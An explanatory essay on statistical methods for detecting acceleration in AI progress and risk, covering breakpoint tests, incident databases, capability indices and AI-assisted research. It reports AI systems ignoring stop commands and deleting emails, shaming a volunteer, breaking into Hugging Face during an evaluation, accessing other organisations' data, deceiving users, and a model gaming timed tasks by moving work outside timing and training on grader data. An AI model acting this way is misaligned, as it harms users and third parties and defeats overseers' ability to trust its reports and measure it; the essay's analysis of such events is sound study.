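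In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (2025) applied a fit of this kind to a score that combines many tests. They simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress and found that they could detect it about three months after it began. This is encouraging, but a simulation contains only the noise and the kind of change that its designers put in. Real progress might speed up gradually, or in only one area.

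A recent slope is also much less certain than a long-run one. From the real data, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 points a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That estimate uses the whole record, and a doubled rate would fall far outside its interval. With evenly spaced readings, a slope fitted to a period a quarter as long would be about eight times as uncertain.

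### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

Trying every date makes a break look more significant than it is. A standard significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference in slope as large as the one observed, assuming that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who searches for the date with the largest difference will find a fairly large one even in a series whose underlying slope never changed.

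The economist Bruce Hansen (1992) describes a less obvious form of the same problem. An analyst might test for a break at 1974 because people generally associate that year's oil shock with a slowdown in many economies. Hansen points out that 1974 stands out only because a slowdown followed it. The analyst has therefore chosen the date after seeing the data, even without running a search, and the standard test is no longer valid. The same applies to a test for a break at the release of a famous AI model, if the model is famous because progress seemed to speed up afterwards.

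The remedy is to disclose the search and require stronger evidence. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed testing every possible date and taking the largest result, but nobody knew how large a result chance would produce. Donald Andrews and others worked this out around 1990. For a change in a single average at a date chosen in advance, a difference usually counts as significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. After a search over the middle 70% of the data, it has to exceed about 2.95. If the average never changed, a difference that large would occur about 1 time in 300 at a date chosen in advance, but a search would find one about 5% of the time. A series with a rising trend needs its own cutoffs, which can be estimated by simulating a steady trend with realistic noise.

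The search leaves out both ends of the data because a segment with very few readings can have almost any slope. Hansen (2012), in the lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, recommends excluding the first and last 15%. In a three-year record, the search then can't find a break in the last five months, which is where someone monitoring AI would most want to look. Detecting a break after three months, as in Ho and colleagues' simulations, would violate this rule in any record longer than 20 months. That doesn't make it wrong, but anyone who relies on so short a period should first check how often the same method finds a break in a series that has none.

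A careful test can also miss a real change. Hansen tested whether the behaviour of US economic growth had changed between 1889 and 1987, in particular how strongly growth in one year carried over into the next. The estimated carry-over was −0.12 up to 1929, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947, and 0.05 after that. Despite these differences, the test could not reject a constant true value. In simulated data where only the carry-over changed, the test detected the change 30% of the time. When the size of the economy's fluctuations changed as well, it did so 11% of the time, no more often than when nothing had changed. The lack of a significant break is therefore weak evidence that a trend has stayed the same, especially in a short or noisy record.

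### Outliers

A single unusual reading can look like a change of pace. Suppose that a score has risen by exactly 1 point a month, and that the newest monthly reading is 7 points too high. A line fitted to the last six readings has a slope of 2, so the pace appears to have doubled. A line fitted to the last twelve has a slope of 1.27. CUSUM has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a month with ten incidents would add 4.93 nats and set off the alarm by itself, even if all ten came from one software fault.

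Later readings can show what happened. If the next few scores return to the old line, the high one was an outlier. If they stay 7 points above the line but rise at the old speed, there was a single jump in capability and no lasting change of pace. The pace has doubled only if they keep rising by 2 points a month. Waiting for these readings lengthens the delay, but an analyst can immediately check whether the result depends on one reading by leaving it out and refitting the line. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends Adams and MacKay's approach so that the method itself allows for outliers.

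### Baselines that absorb the change

All of these methods compare recent data with a baseline. If analysts keep updating the baseline with recent data, it gradually moves toward the new rate, and the change becomes harder to detect.

Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points a year, and then the rate doubles to 20. An analyst compares each year's gain with the average gain of the two years before it. In the first year after the change, the ratio is 2. In the second year it is 1.33, because one of the two baseline years is now a fast one. In the third year it is back to 1, and the analyst reports that progress is normal, although the score is still rising twice as fast as it did before the change.

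Gradual acceleration is even easier to miss. If the pace increases by 20% every year, the same comparison always gives a ratio of 1.31, so a trigger set at 1.5 would never fire. With a fixed baseline, the ratio would reach 2 within four years and 6 after ten.

AI companies' rules that depend on the pace of progress don't all use the same baseline. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Google DeepMind's rule applies when AI has made progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates". The quoted wording doesn't specify which years count as historical, and if that period moves forward over time, a slow acceleration could go unreported. Anthropic's rule compares the pace with what the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. An acceleration caused by AI doesn't automatically raise that baseline, but nobody can observe the baseline,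 so the company has to estimate how fast its researchers would have progressed without AI. The estimate becomes harder to check as memories of working without AI fade.

A fixed baseline can become irrelevant if the test or the meaning of the score changes, and a single unusual year in a short baseline distorts every later comparison. A sensible compromise is to allow revisions, record the reason for each, and keep reporting the comparison with the original baseline.

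### Trends and single readings in hospital patients

Hospitals offer a rare chance to compare trends with single readings, because staff measure patients repeatedly and later learn which ones became critically ill. *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016) made this comparison using records from 269,999 admissions to five Illinois hospitals. In 16,452 of these, the patient had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care, or died on the ward. The researchers used 60% of the data to build statistical models that predicted these events from vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and tested the models on the rest.

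They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case that ended badly than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that used only the current readings scored 0.74, and adding trends raised the score to 0.78.

The improvement depended on how the researchers measured the trend. Adding the slope of the previous six readings raised the AUC for a single vital sign by an average of 0.013, and adding the lowest earlier reading raised it by 0.012. Adding only the change since the previous reading lowered it by 0.002. Random error probably explains much of this gap. If the readings have independent errors with equal variance, the change between two readings is about six times as noisy as a slope through six.

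No single measure of trend was best for every vital sign in a systematic review by Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019), *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*. For heart rate, adding the slope to the current reading raised the score from 0.63 to 0.66. For blood oxygen, adding the slope lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.57, while adding the lowest earlier reading instead raised it to 0.63.

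Brekke and colleagues considered the improvements minor and the evidence weak. Out of 7,366 references, they found only one other study that met their criteria. In that study of 44,531 admissions to a Canadian hospital, vital signs tended to worsen in patients who died and improve in those who survived, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a more recent review of changes to a widely used hospital risk score, describes three studies in which adding earlier readings also improved predictions. One added the patient's worst score from the previous 24 hours, which helped moderately. Another added new categories of oxygen treatment as well, so its improvement may not come from trends alone.

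The hospital results support watching the level and the trend together, rather than replacing the level with the trend, since the 0.78 came from a model that used both. They also suggest measuring a trend over several readings, because the latest change alone made predictions slightly worse. For AI, this would mean tracking both how capable models are and how quickly they are improving, and not treating one surprising release as a change of pace. But Churpek and colleagues could work out how much weight to give each measure because thousands of their patients had become critically ill. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so any weighting of level against trend must rely on judgement.

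## Incident counts as a measure of rising risk

AI incidents happen often enough that we can test whether their rate has changed. An *incident* is, roughly, an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Incident counts and models' scores on capability tests are the two main proxies for AI risk. Incident counts have risen steeply, but some of the things that can raise them don't increase the danger.

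### Who counts incidents

Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI mishaps, as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The archive recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, according to Globaia. RockCyber, a security blog, cites Stanford University's AI Index for later counts of 233 in 2024, up 56% from the year before, and 362 in 2025. TechRound puts the database's 2025 count at 346. Both 2025 counts can be right because editors keep adding incidents from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

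The number of new entries in a given quarter is even less informative. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the editor Daniel Atherton lists 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton's roundup for May to July lists 148, or 37% more. But at least 15 of the 148 concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, which Atherton found by searching back through local news after noticing reports about the election there. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

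The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system in which a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor then picks out incidents and hazards from the groups. The OECD used a different method before November 2024, described in its *Event Registry data*, so a trend line across that date may reflect the change in method.

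Most of these incidents have little to do with losing control of AI. About half of the database's entries involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to a classification by researchers at MIT. The share linked to fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. These harms are real, but because deepfakes make up much of the total, it could double without any change in the chance of catastrophe.

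### Misbehaving AI in everyday use

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, counted incidents closer to the catastrophic risk. They looked for AI systems that acted against their users' wishes, hid what they were doing, or did both, which researchers call *scheming*. The news rarely covers such cases, so they searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots of their conversations with AI or links to them.

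The search found 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. One AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the quality of each post's evidence from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring commands to stop. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that offered code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer.

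Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI cannot by itself explain the rise. But companies also released several popular agent products during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the increase could come from a greater tendency to scheme, more use of agents, or changes in what people report. They could not tell these apart because they had no figure for the total number of interactions.

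The scoring seems fairly reliable. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two human reviewers. However, 74% of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that counted, so a slightly stricter scorer would have found far fewer.

The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) adds that most had caused no major harm, and that incidents averaged a record 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August. The rise from June to July is almost certainly not due to chance, and a CUSUM test with June's rate as its baseline would raise an alarm.

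The choice of baseline matters, though. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, and the study had already found 10.0 a day in the month to 12 March. If the observatory counts incidents the same way the study does, July was roughly a return to that level, and June was unusually low.

### Four reasons for a count to rise

A count of incidents $C$ is the product of four things:

$$C = U \times h \times r \times d.$$

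$U$ is the amount of use, and $h$ is the number of harmful events per use under a fixed definition. $r$ is the chance that such an event gets reported and recorded. $d$ is the breadth of the database's definition, measured as the number of events it admits for each one the fixed definition would. Total harm is $U \times h$, while $r$ and $d$ affect only how much of that harm, and how much else, ends up in the database.

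OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Suppose AI use grew eightfold, as these figures suggest, and incident counts tripled. The other changes in this table are invented.

| Factor | Change |
|---|---|
| Amount of use | × 8 |
| Harm per use | × 0.2 |
| Chance of being reported | × 1.5 |
| Breadth of definition | × 1.25 |
| Incident count | × 3 |

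Harm per use has fallen by 80% even though the incident count has tripled. Total harm has still risen by 60%, because people use AI eight times as much. If reporting and definitions had stayed the same, a tripled count would mean that total harm had tripled and harm per use had fallen by 62.5%. Harm per use is the right measure of whether AI systems are becoming better behaved, but total harm is closer to the hazard rate because both are measured over time.

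The real database grew more slowly than this, from about 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025, or 2.4-fold. This doesn't establish that AI became safer per use, because weekly users are a crude measure of use. Someone who once asked a chatbot a few questions may now leave agents running for hours, and the database also covers robotaxis and facial recognition.

There is good evidence that the chance of an incident being reported changes. Fowler (2026) recounts in *Fragments* that after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Anthropic checked its own models and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organisations' data. Those incidents had already happened, and they were recorded as a result of that check.

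Companies also differ in how much they publish about incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This is poor evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave more often, because a company that publishes less would have fewer entries. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

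The chance that an incident is reported can also fall. People on Twitter stopped remarking on unusual weather within a few years, and users may likewise stop posting screenshots of agents that ignore instructions. The incident count could then level off while the behaviour became more common.

Broad definitions produce some odd entries. The OECD's monitor logged the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of nearly 700 cases as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). It later logged the news of July's higher count as another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The AI Incident Database's welcome page includes a September 2026 entry about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

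### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The models were undergoing an evaluation at the time. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

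The AI Incident Database records all of this as a single incident, number 1604, with 12 reports attached. The incident adds one to the count, as does a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. Counting reports instead would give it more weight, but that would measure press interest. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience might not have counted the incident in its study, which excluded anything that happened in an experiment.

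A single event is also weak evidence about a rate. If the rate of such break-ins had doubled, one break-in would be at most twice as likely as before. The July incident is much better evidence about what is possible. It showed that models under test could escape and attack a real company, which matters for the level of risk whether or not the rate had changed.

News of the break-in probably also affected later counts. The observatory's figure nearly doubled in July, and people who had read about the break-in may have been quicker to notice and post about misbehaving agents. Comparing the daily counts before and after OpenAI's announcement would help check this.

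### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because accidents are too rare to learn from alone. For example, British Airways pilots reported an unidentified object about 50 feet from their aircraft over Surrey. An accident count would omit this encounter, but it received the highest collision-risk rating among 13 reports, according to IBTimes UK's *British Airways Pilots Report 50FT Near-Miss With Mysterious Object* (2026).

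Using near misses to track the risk of disaster assumes that the ratio of near misses to disasters stays fairly constant. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and estimated in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

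Critics reply that small and large accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe, but a decline in slips and falls did not measure the risk of an explosion. Even in aviation, the ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, considers its voluntary reports useful for identifying areas that need attention, but too crude to measure whether flying has become more or less dangerous.

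Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their incidents to aviation near misses and suggest that an increase could give early warning of more serious harm. There is some reason to think so, since an agent that gets round a restriction to delete a file might do the same when more is at stake. But if companies give agents access to power grids or financial systems, the same misbehaviour would do more damage, and a larger share of incidents would end badly even if the count stayed the same.

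Concealment can also distort counts of AI incidents, a problem aviation doesn't have. A count that relies on users noticing deception will miss the most skilful deceivers, so it could fall as systems become more dangerous. In METR's list, five of the 44 agents took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, but none effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that had done either would probably not be on the list.

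### What developers have to report

Laws now require developers to report some incidents, but mostly to governments. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets deadlines counted from when the developer learns of the incident. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reports do not go to the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

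California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer counts as an incident if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody gets hurt. The office is to publish annual anonymized summaries starting in 2027. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules.

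The European rules mostly don't cover misbehaviour that harms nobody. The Next Web gives the example of a disused wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that, after the episode was exposed, OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such things. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. It is also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A count by publication date would show a jump in September that came from the new policy.

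That month the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios. It could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not normally add to a public count of incidents.

### Making counts usable

The simplest improvement is to keep definitions fixed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) sorts aviation incidents into the same categories every year, such as engine failure, smoke or fire, and risk of collision, and counts fatal accidents and serious injuries separately. When the definition of an AI incident has to change, the people keeping the count can use both the old and new definitions for a few months to see how much of any jump comes from the change. They should also record when each incident happened, so that old incidents found later are not mistaken for a recent increase.

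A count also needs a denominator. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each of 14 themes as a share of coverage, which removes the effect of overall growth in coverage but doesn't relate harm to use. AI companies could publish a better measure. According to AiNews, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to review tens of millions of its internal coding agents' work sessions, and the monitor caught everything employees had reported as well as problems they had missed. If OpenAI published the number of serious problems per million sessions, outsiders could track the rate. Whenever it introduced a better monitor, it would have to recheck a sample of sessions with the old one, or improved detection would look like worse behaviour.

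Grading incidents by severity would avoid counting a break-in the same as a broken bus shelter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), placed three of the summer's incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, at Level 2 of its own scale. Different organisations would need to use the same scale, and graders would need to apply it consistently. MIT has begun to test consistency by comparing eight AI models with expert reviewers in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

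Counting only the more serious incidents leaves fewer events, so changes take longer to detect. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's data, 30 incidents scored 7 or more, about six a month. At that rate, detecting a doubling would take about two months if one false alarm were allowed every ten years. Events as serious as the July break-in are far too rare to track this way, so investigators have to examine each one for what it reveals about the systems involved.

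## Measuring the pace of AI capabilities

AI companies release new models every few weeks and test each one, so they produce capability scores far more often than serious incidents occur. A faster rise in capability matters for risk mainly because defences don't speed up by themselves. If models reach a new level of hacking skill every six months instead of every twelve, software companies have half as long to fix the flaws those models can exploit, and the people who test models for dangerous behaviour have half as long to write harder tests.

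Capability can rise without danger rising in proportion, because safeguards can improve too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model released in two versions in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. These safeguards make Fable 5 less dangerous in a criminal's hands, even though the two versions have the same capability.

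A general score can also hide a large difference in a harmful ability. On Anthropic's own index, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a tie within the margins of error. But when Anthropic reported results from a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 had fully succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) makes a similar point about METR's widely shared chart of AI progress. The chart doesn't measure how likely an AI takeover is, though people who fear one cite it as evidence.

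### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which gives each model one score. It uses *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

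$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. With a steepness of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 40 points above it scores 98%. Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so the scale uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 as a fixed point, with its score defined as 130.

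Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ones.

Anthropic looks for a change of pace using only the models that beat all its earlier ones, each at its best settings. It picks a breakpoint, fits a line on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

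This calculation assumes that every point represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Item response theory doesn't remove the problem, because each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, which need not match a fixed amount of usefulness or danger.

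Comparing companies is a partial check on whether a bend in the trend comes from a stretched scale or a real speed-up. If the scale is stretched, every company's models should show the bend when they reach the same score, whatever the date. If one company has really sped up, its trend should bend while its rivals' trends do not. However, when one company reaches a new score first, no one can make this comparison until its rivals reach that score too.

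### Time horizons

To measure time horizons, METR times how long people with the right expertise take over tasks in software and reasoning, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time people need is a strong predictor of whether a model will succeed. If a task takes a person time $t$, the chance that the model completes it is roughly

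$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter.

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model fails about half of the tasks that take a person that long, though it may work for only minutes itself.

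In early 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still gave that figure in February 2026. By November 2026 the estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the old pace and tenfold at the new one. Because the growth is exponential, the pace is the slope of the horizon's logarithm, which has increased by a factor of $7/3.6$, or about 1.9.

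The speed-up appears to have been gradual. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. Each doubling time is only 1.1 to 1.4 times the next, so someone who compared only consecutive figures might never have noticed that the pace had nearly doubled.

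The speed-up may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark that recent training has not targeted, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed one.

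### Claude Mythos Preview as a possible trend break

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. A trend line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Figures in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, show that the size of the apparent speed-up depended heavily on the choice of breakpoint.

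| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

All three ratios depend on the same new model, so they are not independent evidence. The ratio of 4.3 covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. When Anthropic recalculated the scores in June, it gave Mythos Preview 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. An error of 3.3 points, half the width of that interval, would change the slope over two months by about 20 points a year, which is more than the entire earlier slope.

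The interval is probably too narrow as well. Anthropic produced it by repeating the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, and for a simple average this method gives an interval about half the standard width.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was about 1 point above the old trend line. Its closeness to that line could not show whether the company's best models had left the trend, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of model and did not beat Mythos Preview.

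That spring, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for the apparent acceleration. Mythos Preview might be a fluke, since one data point hardly changes a trend. Its score also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic called its greatest uncertainty. The gains were large in some areas. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* looked at about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in developing software exploits.

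Another possible cause of the jump was an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. A company can't make its models five times larger every few months, so growth would return to its old pace after the jump. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the ordinary score of Opus 4.7 as support for this explanation.

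Anthropic might also have been catching up. Its earlier models had lagged on Epoch's public index, and estimates that converted Mythos Preview's score to that index's scale put the model roughly on the industry's trend. Todd presented this as a disagreement between two indices. A reader replied that the conversion used Anthropic's own data and only compared the model with OpenAI's and Google's. If so, the indices did not conflict, because Mythos Preview could be well above Anthropic's trend and still no better than the industry's trend predicted.

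The last possibility was a lasting acceleration, either because models were learning general skills that help with tasks of any length, or because AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the cause was more likely a fluke, in which he included catching up, or a large training run. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not given them significant help, but it could not publish the details.

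Todd named two results to watch. The first was whether the next big releases after Mythos Preview would also be above trend. The second was Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, which would be about six hours if the model had really made six months of progress in two. METR measured it at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May.

Mythos 5 followed nine weeks later, in June, with 161.3 points, 2.4 more than Mythos Preview. That is a pace of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old slope, and Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upwards once without getting steeper. The evidence for this was weak. A doubled pace would have produced a gain of about 5 points, and the 4.3-fold pace about 12. With errors of three or four points on each score, a gain of 2.4 makes the 4.3-fold pace unlikely but doesn't rule out a doubled one.

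Opus 5 then became the first Opus model to score above the old line, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, placed it on the higher Mythos trend. Opus 5 cost half as much as the Mythos-class model, so size no longer seemed to fully explain the higher trend. Anthropic still saw no further change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later used a full year of scores and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

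### Revenue, compute prices and researcher productivity

Todd also looked for signs of acceleration outside the benchmarks. He likes revenue as a measure because customers pay only for AI they find useful, which makes it hard to fake. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

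That apparent acceleration could have come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither has sped up. Todd's test was therefore whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total. Even then, revenue growth would reflect how fast customers were adopting AI, which can change without any change in the models.

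The price of renting AI chips usually falls by about 30% a year as chips improve. In the four months before Todd wrote, it rose by 30%. He expects the price to rise if AI becomes more useful faster than manufacturers can make chips. A chip that rented for $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so its rental price could rise a lot if each worker could replace someone paid $50 an hour. But a shortage of chips or a sudden fashion for AI coding tools would also raise the price.

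Researcher productivity is the most direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the average estimate was about four times as productive. By the autumn, staff were reporting that they were about twelve times as productive, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

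Progress speeds up by much less than these figures, because it also depends on computing power. In the simple model that Cotra uses, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Better algorithms are in turn only part of progress, and the rest comes from training on more chips. If $L$ is the speed-up of labour and $a$ is the share of progress that comes from algorithms, the overall speed-up is

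$$g = (1 - a) + a\sqrt{L}.$$

Cotra's figures correspond to a share between a half and two thirds.

| Speed-up of researchers' labour | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.6× (Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview) | 1.1× to 1.2× |
| 4× (staff estimate for Mythos Preview) | 1.5× to 1.7× |
| 12× (staff estimate, autumn 2026) | 2.2× to 2.6× |

The model tends to overstate the gain in pace because it ignores that each discovery makes the next one harder. In April Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a labour speed-up roughly ten times larger than the fourfold its staff reported. That is equivalent to replacing the square root in the formula with a power of 0.3 or less. The reported fourfold speed-up could therefore double the overall pace or fall far short of doing so, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

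The answers are also doubtful. The fourfold figure came from an informal, voluntary staff poll, and the heaviest AI users were probably the most likely to reply. Respondents had to compare their work with what it would have been without AI, though many had moved on to different tasks since AI arrived. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic also followed up early internal reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found less than they had claimed.

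Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, objects that even accurate reports of individual productivity would not measure a field's progress. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. People notice immediately when they finish tasks faster, but they can judge only in retrospect whether the field has advanced.

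Self-reports might still reveal a change if staff always overestimated by the same factor. The factor would cancel out between surveys, so a rise from four to twelve would mean a real tripling. But there is no evidence that the factor stays the same, and excitement about a new model could easily increase it.

### Saturated tests

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right, which researchers call *saturation*. In item response theory, a question that a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly provides about a thirteenth as much information about the model's capability as an equally discriminating question with a 50% chance. Most of the benchmarks used in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is one reason its score was so uncertain.

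Anthropic used to rule out dangerous capabilities with a set of automated research tasks, because a model that failed them could not be close to speeding up AI research dramatically. Mythos 5 passed the highest human threshold on all but one, so the tasks no longer measure how much further the model can go. Scores can also be misleading for other reasons. Mythos Preview cheated on two of the tasks, once by moving its calculations outside the timed part of the program and once by training on the data that the grader used. Anthropic excluded those attempts. In June it also discovered that earlier scores on the timed task had depended on which processor each run happened to use.

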